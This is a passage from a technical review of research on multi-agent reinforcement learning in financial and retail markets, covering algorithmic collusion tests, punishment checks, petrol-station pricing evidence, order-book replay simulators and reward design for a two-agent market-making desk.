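*Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) points out that the Nash benchmark does not match Lillo and Macrì's simulator. The benchmark comes from a game in which both sellers' orders have a temporary impact on the price each seller receives, while in the simulator only the seller's own order does. In the correct equilibrium for the simulator, the sellers trade faster and incur higher costs, so pairs with costs below the benchmark are also below the true Nash cost.

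The mismatch matters more for another test, in which one agent learned against a partner that always followed the benchmark schedule. The learner copied that schedule, which Lillo and Macrì interpreted as finding the best response. In their simulator, however, a faster schedule would have cost about 3% less. That is roughly the difference between the two benchmarks, so the learner's error was about as large as the effect under study.

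Lillo and Macrì are cautious about the word "collusion". They cite a definition that requires a scheme to reward firms that keep to the arrangement and punish those that depart from it. Low costs alone do not show that such a scheme exists, nor does a fast seller paired with a slow one. To test for one, they recommend disturbing one agent's action and watching how the other responds. They also note that slower selling could harm other traders, because prices then take longer to reflect the information behind the sales.

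### The effect of memory

Koulouris and Campajola asked what agents must observe for their costs to fall below the Nash benchmark. They first trained agents that chose a full schedule in advance, so they could not react during the sale. When both sellers' orders created temporary impact, the agents' costs settled near the benchmark.

Koulouris and Campajola then trained Q-learners whose inputs were the current price, their remaining shares and the period. Both sellers traded at the same moment, and exploration no longer favoured equal selling. Over ten runs, the pairs stayed close to the Nash benchmark. The price had almost no effect on the trained networks' outputs, so the researchers redesigned the networks to give it more weight. The price then affected the agents' decisions, but most pairs still stayed near the benchmark.

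When the agents could also see the earlier prices and their own earlier trades from the same sale, both sellers now had lower trading costs than the Nash benchmark in many runs. They began close to the Nash schedule, slowed in the middle, and sold the rest as the deadline approached. They did not reach equal selling or return to the Nash schedule, even with up to 60,000 episodes of training.

A price history contains information that the current price lacks. A seller that also remembers its own trades can work out how much its partner has sold, and could respond to a partner who sells too quickly. Memory changed what the agents learned in the experiment, but perhaps for a different reason. The Q-learners' reward subtracted a penalty of *a* times the square of each sale, on top of the price impact. The reported cost does not include this penalty, which makes large sales less attractive and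 so leads the sellers to sell more slowly in equilibrium. With fixed schedules, two sellers in equilibrium under the penalised reward would each incur a cost of about $13.3, which lies between the cost of equal selling and the $13.66 benchmark. Memory may have helped the agents to cooperate, or to find the equilibrium of the penalised reward.

The same penalty could explain why agents in the schedule experiments learned a schedule suited to a different version of the game. When only a seller's own orders had temporary impact, the agents' costs fell below that game's Nash benchmark, which looked like cooperation. However, their schedules nearly matched the Nash schedule of the version in which both sellers' orders count. One agent trained against a partner fixed on that schedule also copied it. Koulouris and Campajola suggest that agents without feedback had too little information to tell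 the two versions apart, but the agents were learning from their rewards, which did differ. If those rewards included the extra penalty, the best response to the fixed schedule would start at 18.3 shares and end at 4.6, close to the schedule's own 18.9 and 4.2.

### A forced first trade

Koulouris and Campajola (2026) later ran the test that Lillo and Macrì had recommended. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, they trained ten pairs of PPO agents for 40,000 episodes each. Each agent had its own network, its own reward and a memory of the current sale, and the reward no longer included the extra penalty. In all ten pairs, both agents paid less than the Nash cost for sellers who can react, but more than the cost of equal selling.

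This comparison alone does not establish cooperation, because two agents that had learned the equilibrium in fixed schedules would pay about $14.14 each, which is also below the $14.90 benchmark. Koulouris and Campajola therefore checked whether a seller could profit by leaving the learned schedule. They averaged the schedules of all the trained agents, fixed one seller to that average, and trained a new agent against it. In each of ten runs, the new agent paid less than it would have by following the average schedule. The average schedule is therefore not an equilibrium when both sellers are committed to it, although even a very small gain would be enough to show this.

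They next returned to the original pairs, whose partners could still react. They forced one agent to make the first trade of the profitable schedule, then let it follow its own learned policy again. Its partner could not respond in the first period because the two trade simultaneously. From the second to the fifth period, the partner sold more than usual, which lowered the price while the first agent still had shares to sell. Later, the partner sold less than usual.

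Koulouris and Campajola applied two checks to decide whether this counts as punishment. The first compares three costs for the agent that deviates:

- C_B, its cost with no deviation
- C₀, its cost if it deviates and the partner keeps to its usual schedule
- C_R, its cost if it deviates and the partner reacts

The gain from deviating is G = C_B − C₀, and the loss from the partner's reaction is H = C_R − C₀. Punishment deters the deviation if H is at least as large as G. H was larger than G in all 10,000 test cases, which covered ten pairs, with each member deviating in 500 episodes.

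The second check tests whether the partner changed its timing enough to cause the loss. It measures the share of the partner's stock that moved from one period to another, weighted by how much a sale's timing affects the deviator's prices. This share must exceed a minimum that depends on G and on how the deviator adjusted its later trades. It did so in every run, but the minimum comes from an inequality that always holds in this game. Any case that passes the first check must therefore pass the second, which confirms the accounting but adds no separate evidence of punishment.

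### Whether the threat keeps the outcome stable

Training was stable in the sense that all ten pairs ended with similar schedules, but the average schedule is not stable in the sense of being a Nash equilibrium when the partner cannot react. A pair of policies that react to each other might be an equilibrium, because if one seller sold faster to get a better price, the other's response would cancel the gain.

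The forced trade supports this only for a single deviation in the first period. It does not rule out a gain from deviating for several periods or from adapting to the punishment. A fuller test would train a new agent against a frozen policy that still reacts to the new agent's trades. Koulouris and Campajola's new agent faced a fixed schedule, so its trades could not trigger punishment.

The 10,000 test cases also provide only about as much evidence as 20 different ones, because there was almost no noise, so the 500 episodes for each pair were nearly identical.

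The punishment was also small, since the partner sold at most about a tenth of a share more per period, out of 100 shares. By the game's price formula, selling so few shares earlier can cost the deviator only a few cents. At the highest noise level in Lillo and Macrì's study, chance alone would typically change the cost of one sale by more than a dollar. A partner would also find it hard to notice a small deviation, because one extra share moves the price by a tenth of a cent and the noise moves it by about a cent. Koulouris and Campajola list stronger noise as a question for future work.

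The partner's punishment left its own average cost about the same as if it had ignored the deviation. But when Koulouris and Campajola sampled thousands of similar schedules, they found some that would have cost the partner less and hurt the deviator less. The threat of punishment can still deter a seller that expects it. Once a deviation has happened, though, the partner would do better not to carry out the threat, and further training on such cases might remove the punishment.

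Training records are consistent with deterrence but do not establish it. First trades close to the tested deviation, and the extra selling that followed them, became more common until about episode 18,000 and then declined. Punishment could have discouraged the deviations, but the agents' random exploration also shrank steadily over the first 30,000 episodes, which would have made unusual first trades rarer even without punishment.

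*ABIDES-MARL* shows what retraining against frozen policies can reveal. In its simulated market, a trader buys 1,000 shares while an informed trader and several market makers also learn. The paper does not compute a Nash equilibrium for this full game, so it cannot report how far the learned policies are from one. It calls a result "equilibrium-like" if separate training runs produce similar markets and returns, and explicitly does not claim that such a result is a Nash equilibrium.

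After joint training, the researchers froze the other agents and trained the buyer again for 500 episodes. When the others used simple linear rules, the retrained buyer paid less in nine of the ten settings where a comparison was possible. Splitting the order equally, which needs no learning, beat the jointly trained policy in all ten. Some of these buyers also had a penalty for waiting, which the reported cost leaves out. In the two comparisons without that penalty, retraining still cut the cost, from 101% to 80% of the opening price in one and from 15% to 11% in the other.

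The buyer's learning algorithm was generally strong enough for the task, since it had closely matched the known best schedule in a market with fixed price impact. However, its jointly trained policy was not a best response to the agents it had trained with. When the other agents could use more flexible rules, retraining for 500 more episodes lowered the cost in only seven of twelve settings. The buyer had not necessarily reached a best response in the other five, because 500 episodes may have been too few to find a better policy.

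## Long simulations of rival learners, and field data on pricing

The execution agents above trained for a fixed number of episodes, so their policies may still have been changing when training stopped. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) instead ran rival learners, each with its own reward, until their policies stopped changing, which took hundreds of thousands of decisions.

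### Two firms that set prices

In their game, two firms sell similar products and set prices simultaneously in each period. Each firm runs its own Q-learner, with the firm's profit as the reward. The learner chooses from 15 prices, and its state is the pair of prices the firms set in the previous period, so it has 15² = 225 states and a table of 3,375 values. In the one-period Nash equilibrium, prices are about 47% above cost. If the firms maximised their joint profit, the markup would be about twice as large.

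Each firm chooses a random price in period t with probability e^(−βt). Calvano and colleagues stopped a run once both firms' preferred price in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 periods, or after a billion periods. Nearly all runs settled. Settling took 850,000 periods on average in the middle of the range of settings they tested, where β = 10⁻⁵, and from about 400,000 to several million periods elsewhere.

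These counts depend heavily on the exploration schedule the researchers chose, because the policies settled only when exploration had almost ended. At β = 10⁻⁵, about 0.7% of prices are still random after 500,000 periods, and about 0.02% after 850,000.

In the setting studied most closely, the firms gained on average 85% of the difference between Nash profit and joint-monopoly profit. Prices sometimes kept changing after the policies had settled, because a policy responds to the previous prices. In 24% of runs the prices alternated between two combinations, and in another 12% they followed a longer cycle. In about half of the runs, each firm's policy was a best response to the other's at the prices the firms reached. Across all runs, a firm could have improved its payoff by only 0.2% on average.

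To find out why neither firm undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and both firms usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the first cut. The cut with the highest immediate profit was unprofitable overall in more than 95% of runs. The rival's response was similar in kind to the extra selling in the execution game.

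Firms that could not punish each other learned to compete. Without memory, their extra profits were small. When they gave later profits little weight (a discount factor of 0.35), their extra profits fell to 16%. Rounding prices to the available grid could account for up to 12 of those 16 percentage points.

More firms meant larger tables and smaller gains. With three firms, each table had about 50,000 values and the gain was 64%. With four, each had over 750,000 and the gain was 56%. Part of this decline came from incomplete learning, since the three-firm gain rose to nearly 75% with more exploration and a lower learning rate.

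### Whether such slow learning can matter

If firms changed prices every five minutes, 850,000 periods would last about eight years. Costs and competitors would change many times in that time, and few firms would tolerate so much random pricing. Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open problem but give several reasons why it may not rule out collusion in practice.

Profits start to rise long before the policies settle. Firms can also train their software in a simulator, where a whole run takes a few seconds. But a policy learned with one partner may not work well with another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners and turned exploration off, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

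A tenth of eight years is still about ten months. The new partners had also trained in exactly the market they then shared, which real firms could not arrange.

Periods are much shorter in financial markets. At one decision a second, 850,000 decisions take about 36 trading days of six and a half hours. But Calvano and colleagues caution that their model does not apply directly to financial markets, where supply and demand work differently and firms usually have less market power.

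### Faster learners and irregular timing

Tabular Q-learning is slow because each observation changes only one value. A neural network also adjusts its estimates for similar prices, so it can learn from far fewer decisions. Murthy and Pandey (*Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing*, 2026) trained two firms with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor–critic method for continuous actions. When both firms changed prices every half unit of time, each made 36,000 decisions over 300 episodes of 60 units. Average prices levelled off by about episode 200.

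Murthy and Pandey measure the outcome with a collusion index,

Δ = (average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price)

where the Nash price is 0.473 and the monopoly price is 0.925. An index based on profits, like the 85% above, would be about 0.15 to 0.20 higher. They then let each firm change its price at random times, once per unit on average, and delayed its view of the rival's price. The table gives the mean and spread over five runs.

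| Timing of price changes | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms together, every half unit | 0.785 | 0.69 ± 0.11 |
| Random times, no delay | 0.635 | 0.36 ± 0.08 |
| Random times, delay of 1 unit | 0.599 | 0.28 ± 0.09 |
| Random times, delay of 2 units | 0.609 | 0.30 ± 0.10 |

The firms with random timing made only half as many decisions, which could have slowed their learning, but this explains little of the drop. In another test, firms that changed prices twice per unit on average still had an index of only 0.40 without a delay. The evidence that delay matters is weaker, since the fall from 0.36 to 0.28 is about the size of the spread between runs.

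Murthy and Pandey's explanation is that a firm can respond promptly to a rival's move when both update together, but with random timing the rival may have moved again before the firm responds. They did not force a price cut to test this, so high prices could reflect punishment or a failure to find a better price. They acknowledge that more training might raise prices under delay.

Some faster learners never settled. With five price changes per unit and a delay of 1, prices spiralled above the monopoly level in two of five runs, with an index above 1.9. The other three runs had an index of about 0.35. The average was 1.03, close to the value for a perfect cartel, although no individual run was near it.

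Murthy and Pandey attribute the instability to the critic, which updates many times before it has stored enough varied experience. They suggest several remedies but did not test them. Training was stable at the same high rate of price changes with the other three delays they tried, so a high rate alone does not cause the problem.

### Informed traders who hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, study Q-learners that act as speculators in a financial market. Each period brings a new asset, and the speculators have private information about what it will be worth at the end of the period. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, and a third group of investors ignores the news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price, weighing pricing errors against the cost of holding inventory.

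A simplified example shows why speculators might hold back. Suppose two of them know that an asset is worth $1.20 more than its current price, and each share they buy raises the price they both pay by 0.1 cents. If each buys 400 shares, the price rises by 80 cents and each earns $160. Neither can earn more by changing only its own order. If each buys only 300, the price rises by 60 cents and each earns $180. The price then reflects half of their information instead of two thirds.

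This restraint is not an equilibrium in a single period, because a speculator can earn more, $202.50, by buying 450 shares while the other buys 300. Dou and colleagues find two ways learners can still end up holding back.

One is a price trigger, under which the speculators trade lightly after the price reacts moderately to news and heavily after it reacts strongly. In the example, an order for 450 shares raises the price by 75 cents instead of 60, which the other speculator can notice. The deviator's extra $22.50 is less than the $40 it would lose over two periods of heavy trading by both.

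The Q-learners reach this pattern by trial and error. While they explore, heavy trading looks best because it pays well against partners that act at random. As exploration falls, they all trade heavily, and the estimated value of doing so drops towards its Nash level. Occasional experiments then reveal that light trading earns more after a moderate price reaction. Once all the learners trade lightly after moderate reactions, such reactions become common and keep them trading lightly. After a strong reaction, heavy trading is still best.

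A price trigger requires informative prices. If noise traders often move the price by 50 cents, a difference of 15 cents is hard to detect. The investors who ignore the news must also make up enough of the market. Without them, speculators have to trade so cautiously to protect their information that prices reveal little about anyone's orders.

In other markets, a learning bias can have a similar effect. Suppose a speculator's partner buys 300 shares, and the speculator has correctly estimated that it earns $202.50 by ordering 450 shares and $180 by ordering 300. Noise traders then raise the price by another 60 cents, and an order for 450 shares loses $67.50. If the speculator uses a learning rate of 0.1 and ignores later rewards, its estimate for 450 shares falls to $175.50. It now prefers 300 shares and rarely tries 450 again, so the estimate stays too low.

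If noise traders had lowered the price by 60 cents instead, the estimate would have risen to $229.50. The speculator would have kept buying 450 shares, and later results would have corrected the error. Estimates raised by good luck therefore tend to be corrected, while those lowered by bad luck can persist. Large orders are more prone to lasting underestimates because their profits vary more. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues compare how the two mechanisms respond to market conditions.

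| | Price trigger | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| **Where it appears** | Little noise and many investors who ignore the news | Much noise or few such investors |
| **Less noise** | Raises extra profits | Lowers extra profits |
| **More weight on later profits** | Raises extra profits | Has little effect |
| **Who mainly pays** | Investors who ignore the news | Noise traders |

Under both mechanisms, speculators earned more than in the one-period Nash equilibrium. Prices reflected less information, were further from the asset's value, and moved more in response to trades. Dou and colleagues describe the experiments as a qualitative proof of concept, so the direction of these effects matters more than their size in any simulation. In the 2024 version, they describe a paradox in which informative prices make a price trigger possible, but the resulting collusion makes prices less informative.

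Whether the outcome would last depends on which of the two mechanisms produces it. A price trigger can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, but under the learning bias, one speculator could gain by trading more heavily, so a competitor with better software should be able to exploit the bias. Dou and colleagues reply that speculators may avoid better algorithms because if one upgraded, the rest would follow and all would lose. But the first to upgrade still gains until the others catch up, so Dou and colleagues are assuming the restraint they mean to explain. The simulated speculators also all used the same algorithm and settings, which makes collusion easier, though Dou and colleagues say this uniformity is not strictly necessary.

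Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the learners have no agreement or intent. That distinction matters legally, but prices are less accurate whatever the behaviour is called.

### Market makers and persistent overpricing

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, report competition without collusion. They trained one market maker, froze it, and then trained a second against it. When the two were tested together, the second handled 63% of trades and earned 275, compared with 193 for the first, and their quotes differed. Wang and colleagues suggest the makers did not collude because they could not influence the mid price, which followed a random process.

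The training also gave them little opportunity. They never learned at the same time, and neither could observe the other's quotes.

Some results suggest that competition was weak. Two copies of the second maker quoted an average spread of 4.24, compared with 4.19 for one copy alone, and together they earned about as much as one did alone. A third maker, trained to reduce the second maker's profit, quoted a narrower spread and earned 234 against it, while the two copies earned only 219 and 223 against each other. Profits varied by about 20 between episodes, but on average a copy could apparently have gained by quoting more narrowly. Different quotes and a lack of coordination are therefore weak evidence that prices were competitive.

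Prices can also stay too high without punishment or a learning bias. Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Handshake*, prove this for a market maker that chooses how strongly trades move the price and a trader that chooses how much to buy or sell. Each agent values its holdings at the current price, so its expected gain in a round is

expected price change × shares held

If one agent holds 300 shares and the other 700, a one-cent rise adds $3 to the first agent's wealth and $7 to the second's. Their separate rewards share a common part proportional to their total holdings. Foscari and colleagues prove that a broad class of gradient learners reaches, in finite time, policies with persistent overpricing and keeps them. If total holdings are zero, one agent's gain is the other's loss and the effect disappears.

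The proof shows that ordinary portfolio rewards can align two rivals, but the effect is probably larger in the model than it would be in a real market. In one simulation with fixed policies, 70% of trades are purchases that raise the price by 25%, and the rest are sales that lower it by 25%. The price then doubles relative to the asset's fundamental value about every ten rounds. Outside investors and short sellers would normally limit such a rise by selling the overpriced asset, but the model includes neither.

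### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for effects of pricing software among German petrol stations, which must report every price change in real time. The software became widely available to them in 2017. Nobody published a list of the stations that bought it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour.

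Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise the final design in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. It uses four signs of adoption: the number of price changes per day, the speed of response to competitors, the response to oil-price shocks, and the response to weather shocks. A station counts as an adopter if its largest breaks in at least two of these fall within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly around the middle of 2017.

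Stations that adopted the software might have differed from others anyway, for example by having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted adoption at each station from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's support for the software should not depend on conditions at one station. This method would still mislead if brands changed their pricing strategy in other ways at the same time.

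Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did. Harrington (2024) quotes the paper's finding that margins in these small markets did not rise unless every station adopted. If the software had only predicted demand better, a single adopter or a station without competitors should have gained too. The pattern therefore suggests that the software weakened competition.

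In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues used three signs of adoption and found an average effect of 9%. Margins began to rise only about a year after all stations in a market had adopted. In markets with two adopters, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Matching cuts immediately resembles the punishment in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, and the year's delay could be the time the software needed to learn it.

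A year contains about 105,000 five-minute periods, an eighth of the 850,000 in the simulations. If learning caused the delay, the software must have learned faster than a Q-learner that starts untrained. That is plausible, because Clark and Ershov report that commercial algorithms first train on past data. The delay could also have come from software updates or from managers gradually giving the software more control.

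The price records cannot settle this because they do not show which algorithm each station used. Harrington names a2i Systems as a widely adopted supplier, but two stations in the same market might have used the same product or different ones. If they used the same product, its supplier could have coordinated their prices without either algorithm learning to do so. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand.

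The records also do not show whether the algorithms had converged. Average margins can stay level while policies are still changing, and prices can keep moving under fixed policies, as they did in some of Calvano and colleagues' runs. Researchers would need the software itself to run a best-response check for an equilibrium.

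## Experiments on recorded order books

Records such as those from German petrol stations capture real behaviour, but nobody can rerun them with a different pricing program. Recorded order books allow a partial rerun. A replay simulator feeds a day's recorded orders, together with new orders from learning agents, into a matching engine (the program that pairs buyers with sellers). The agents trade against orders that real traders placed, but those traders cannot react to the agents.

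### Live agents and recorded traders

In Mohl and colleagues' simulator, JaxMARL-HFT, each agent's action becomes one or more order messages. The simulator shuffles the agents' messages so that no agent always trades first, and places them ahead of the next batch of recorded messages. It then matches all the orders by price and arrival time. An agent's quote trades only when another order reaches it, so an agent in replay still faces the risk that the price moves against it after the trade.

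Replay becomes less accurate once an agent has changed the book. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (Coletta, Jerome and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which 20 shares are on offer at $100 and more at $101. An agent that buys 40 shares takes the 20 at $100 and 20 more at $101, so the best ask rises to $101. If the next recorded message is an order to sell at $100, replay still adds it to the book and the best ask returns to $100, though a real seller who had just seen a large purchase might have asked for $102.

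Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, measured this effect by adding single orders twice the size of the best quote to a replayed morning of trading. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path. When they placed a large order among 100 simulated traders who could react, the price settled at a new level instead. Replay could not have produced this lasting change, but its size is weak evidence about real markets because the simulated traders acted partly at random.

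In the earlier model with two sellers, both hurry to sell because each sale permanently lowers the price. If κ, the permanent part of price impact, is zero, selling equal amounts in every period is both the Nash equilibrium and the cheapest joint schedule. Two sellers trained on replayed order books could therefore appear to cooperate only because the simulator leaves out most of the permanent impact that makes them compete.

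*Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) argues that replay should be accurate if the agent's orders are too small to change later order flow much, but warns that this assumption fails when the agent accounts for a large share of volume. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) notes that a simulator that ignores its user's market impact overstates profits and understates risk.

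One alternative is a neural network that generates the next order from the current state of the book, including the agent's own trades. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, tested five such networks on five stocks by feeding 100 small orders in one direction into the generated market. In real markets, price impact grows roughly with the square root of the total quantity traded, so doubling that quantity raises impact by about 41%, but in the generated markets it raised impact by 55% to 131%. Real impact also fades to about two thirds of its peak soon after trading stops, but the networks showed no credible fading. Nigmatulin and colleagues conclude that these networks are not yet suitable for training execution agents. They also found no measurable relation between quantity and impact in unaltered replay.

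A market that reacts unrealistically can also mislead a learning agent. Coletta and colleagues found that a very simple market maker earned large, steady profits in their generated market. A learning agent would probably exploit such a flaw instead of learning to trade.

### What replay can show about equilibrium

The recorded traders have no policies that could be best responses, because their orders are a fixed part of the environment. Any equilibrium on replayed data is therefore an equilibrium among the learning agents alone, in a market where the other traders do not react to them.

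Replay is well suited to a best-response check. Researchers can run the same day twice with only one agent's policy changed, or freeze one agent and retrain the other on the same recorded orders. If the retrained agent earns more on days it has not seen, the original pair was not at an equilibrium of the simulated game. If it doesn't, the pair may be at an equilibrium of that game, but real competitors, unlike the recorded orders, might respond in ways that make another policy better.

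### Several orders and one cash balance

An early experiment on cooperating execution agents used a simpler replay, with recorded stock prices but no order book. In *Learning Multi-Agent Intention-Aware Communication for Optimal Multi-Order Execution in Finance*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave each agent one order to complete within a day. Every half hour, each agent chose to trade none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of its order. Buyers drew on a shared cash balance, which sellers replenished. If buyers tried to spend more than the balance, the simulator cut all their purchases by the same proportion.

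All agents received the same reward, which was the average of the rewards for the individual orders. Each order's reward reflected how favourable its price was compared with the day's average, with penalties subtracted for large trades and for running out of cash.

Before each trade, the agents exchanged their intended actions in several rounds. Suppose two agents intend to spend $60,000 and $50,000 when only $80,000 is available, and a third plans to sell later. Once they know one another's plans, a buyer can wait or the seller can sell earlier. During training, each round receives credit equal to the improvement it makes to the joint plan's estimated value. If the estimates after the first, second and third rounds are 5, 7 and 8, the rounds receive 5, 2 and 1, which add up to the final plan's estimated value.

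The table gives results for the first test period in each country, averaged over six seeds. Gains are in basis points (hundredths of a percent) relative to the day's average price.

| Agents | China: gain | China: time without cash | US: gain | US: time without cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately, no communication | 21.6 | 40.4% | 4.0 | 14.2% |
| Share observations | 22.5 | 2.6% | 6.5 | 2.3% |
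| Share intended actions | 28.4 | 1.2% | 8.1 | 1.0% |

The agents without communication also had separate rewards, so the fall in cash shortages between the first two rows could come from either the messages or the common reward. The last two rows are a better test of sharing intentions because both methods used the same kind of communication channel. Sharing intended actions gave higher gains in all six test periods, by 1.2 to 5.9 basis points.

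Fang and colleagues also report that the intended actions converged, changing less from round to round, and that more than three rounds brought little benefit. This convergence happens within a single decision and is different from policies converging during training. The agents affected each other only through cash. Their trades never moved the recorded prices, so the experiment is evidence about sharing a budget rather than about price impact.

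### A market maker that stopped trading

Mohl and colleagues trained their market maker and execution agent on a year of orders for Amazon stock, about 400 million in all. The execution agent had to buy or sell 600 shares in each episode.

The simulator runs both the market and the learning on a graphics processor, with thousands of episodes in parallel. Its largest reported speed-ups, of 200 to 240 times, are over the group's own version for ordinary processors, with ten learning agents of each type. The group used that baseline because the other simulators it tested could not train several agents at once. With one agent of each type, as in the trading experiment, the speed-up was about 5 to 35 times.

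The simulator still completed about 22,000 steps a second with one agent of each type acting at random and 100 recorded messages per step. At that rate, the 720 million ten-step episodes in the earlier V-learning example would take just under four days, not counting the time spent on learning. But a year of orders for Amazon stock contains only about 400,000 separate episodes of that length, so each would have to be used about 1,800 times. Faster simulation reduces the time needed to reuse data but doesn't add new market conditions.

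Mohl and colleagues describe the training as converging because the loss and the reward levelled off on both training and validation data. The market makers still lost about 0.2 ticks on average (a tick is the smallest price step an exchange allows), and they rarely traded. Lejmi reports that the trained maker chose not to trade on 61.1% to 97.7% of steps, depending on the seed.

A maker that never trades cannot lose money, and a penalty for holding stock makes trading even less attractive. When Mohl and colleagues tried a list of actions that forced the maker to quote at every step, it performed markedly worse. Staying out of the market may therefore have been close to the best policy available. But a maker whose reward counted losses on its holdings lost 0.2 ticks and would have scored higher by never trading, so its flat training curve was not evidence that it had found an exact best response.

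Mohl and colleagues also compared each trained agent with a standard strategy. The execution agent's standard was to buy or sell equal amounts over time, and the market maker's was a well-known pricing formula. Both trained agents beat their standards, and the execution agent did worse against the trained market maker than against the formula. This rules out switching to the standard strategy as an improvement for either agent. Retraining one agent against a frozen copy of the other would have searched for many other possible improvements.

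### A quoter and a risk manager

Lejmi's MSc thesis at the London School of Economics builds on this simulator and treats the reluctance to trade as a problem of rewards and actions. Removing the no-trade option did not solve the problem in a preliminary test, because the market maker quoted prices so far from the market that nobody traded with it.

The data come from Polymarket, an exchange for bets on future events. One type of contract pays 1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute period higher and 0 otherwise, and the other type pays the reverse. Lejmi trained on four days and tested on a fifth, two weeks later. Polymarket publishes only the total quantity at each price, so Lejmi had to infer the individual orders. When the total fell without a trade, the reconstruction removed an order at random from the queue. This guess affects an agent's place in the queue and therefore some of its fills.

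The redesigned single market maker observes the five best price levels on each side, the balance between buy and sell orders, recent price movements, its own position and the time left, whereas the original observes only the spread and its inventory. The redesign also replaces the penalty for holding inventory with limits on position and losses.

In the two-agent desk, the quoter and the risk manager see the same market observations but different information about the desk's positions. The quoter sees its own holdings and the positions the risk manager has just closed. The risk manager sees a table of up to eight open positions, ordered from worst to best, with the size, entry price, age and current gain or loss of each.

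The quoter's 18 actions are seven symmetric pairs of quotes placed up to 13 ticks from the best prices, six uneven pairs, four one-sided quotes, and not trading. The risk manager has 21 actions. It can do nothing, close one of the eight positions, or close a quarter, half or all of the losing, winning, long or short positions. It closes positions immediately at the best available price.

At each step, let s be what the quoter gains by trading at a better price than the mid price, v the change in value of the existing holdings, and c the cost of closing positions. The bare split pays

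quoter: s

risk manager: v − c

The two rewards add up to the desk's profit, D = s + v − c. Suppose the quoter buys one unit at 49 when the mid price is 50. The mid price then falls to 46, and the risk manager sells the unit at 45. The quoter receives 1 for buying below the mid price, while the risk manager receives −4 for the fall and −1 for the cost of selling. The quoter learns to buy again because its own reward was positive, even though the desk lost 4.

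The risk manager cannot refuse the purchase and can only limit the damage afterwards, so more careful learning by either agent would not remove the problem. The pair could settle on an equilibrium in which the quoter trades too much and the desk loses money. As in the earlier transfer example, the cause is how the firm divides its profit.

Lejmi's first repair blends each agent's reward with half the desk's profit:

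reward = (1 − λ) × own reward + λ × D/2

At λ = 0.3, the quoter in this example receives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1, so it still gains from a trade that costs the desk 4. Its reward becomes negative only when λ is above one third.

The second repair raises or lowers the quoter's reward according to how the price moves in the five steps after each fill. With a weight of 0.3, a fall of 4 subtracts 1.2 and changes the reward from 1 to −0.2. This connects the loss to the decision that caused it, without making the quoter's reward depend on everything the risk manager does. The final version combines the blend with half this adjustment, introduced gradually, and adds a limit on losses that tightens during training. In the example, the quoter's reward would eventually be 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. All versions also give the risk manager a small reward for closing positions at a good time.

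### Smaller losses and less trading

The table gives the average result per episode on the held-out day, near the end of training. The last column shows the loss divided by the number of units traded in a 250-step episode. This figure is approximate because the trading volumes may not come from the same episodes as the losses.

| Configuration | Result (ticks) | Steps without trading by choice | Units traded per step | Loss per unit (ticks) |
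|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohl and colleagues' maker, retrained | −46.1 | 19.2% | 0.056 | 3.3 |
| Redesigned single maker | −9.6 | 4.4% | 0.032 | 1.2 |
| Bare split | −72.3 | 1.6% | 0.112 | 2.6 |
| Blended rewards | −41.0 | 4.7% | 0.068 | 2.4 |
| Charge for later price moves | −5.9 | 20.4% | 0.032 | 0.7 |
| All repairs combined | −4.3 | 19.7% | 0.022 | 0.8 |

A desk that never traded would score zero, which is better than every result in the table.

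Lejmi says in advance that an improvement should count as withdrawal from trading if the no-trade share rises sharply with it. By that test, the gains from the last two repairs are doubtful, since the share rose from 1.6% to about 20%. Trading volume is a better measure of withdrawal, because a maker can also withdraw by quoting far from the market. The redesigned single maker chose the no-trade option much less often than the original, but it traded 43% fewer units.

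Blending the rewards reduced the loss by 43% and the volume by 39%, so most of that improvement came from trading less. The charge for later price moves did more, reducing the loss per unit from 2.6 ticks to 0.7, which suggests that the quoter became better at avoiding bad trades. Combining all the repairs did not reduce the loss per unit any further, and the change from −5.9 to −4.3 is about what the lower volume would produce.

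The results were better in a separate test of the final policies without random choices. The bare split lost money in 45 of 48 episodes, the blended desk in 39, the combined version in 8 and the desk with the charge in 6. Over all 48 episodes, the desk with the charge gained a total of 133 ticks and the combined version 67. Lejmi rightly does not take these small gains as evidence of profitability, because the averages in the table are still negative.

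The episodes also provide less evidence than the same number of independent episodes would. They all come from one day, markets five minutes apart follow the same Bitcoin price, and each market appears twice, once for each side of the bet.

### Better training scores and worse results

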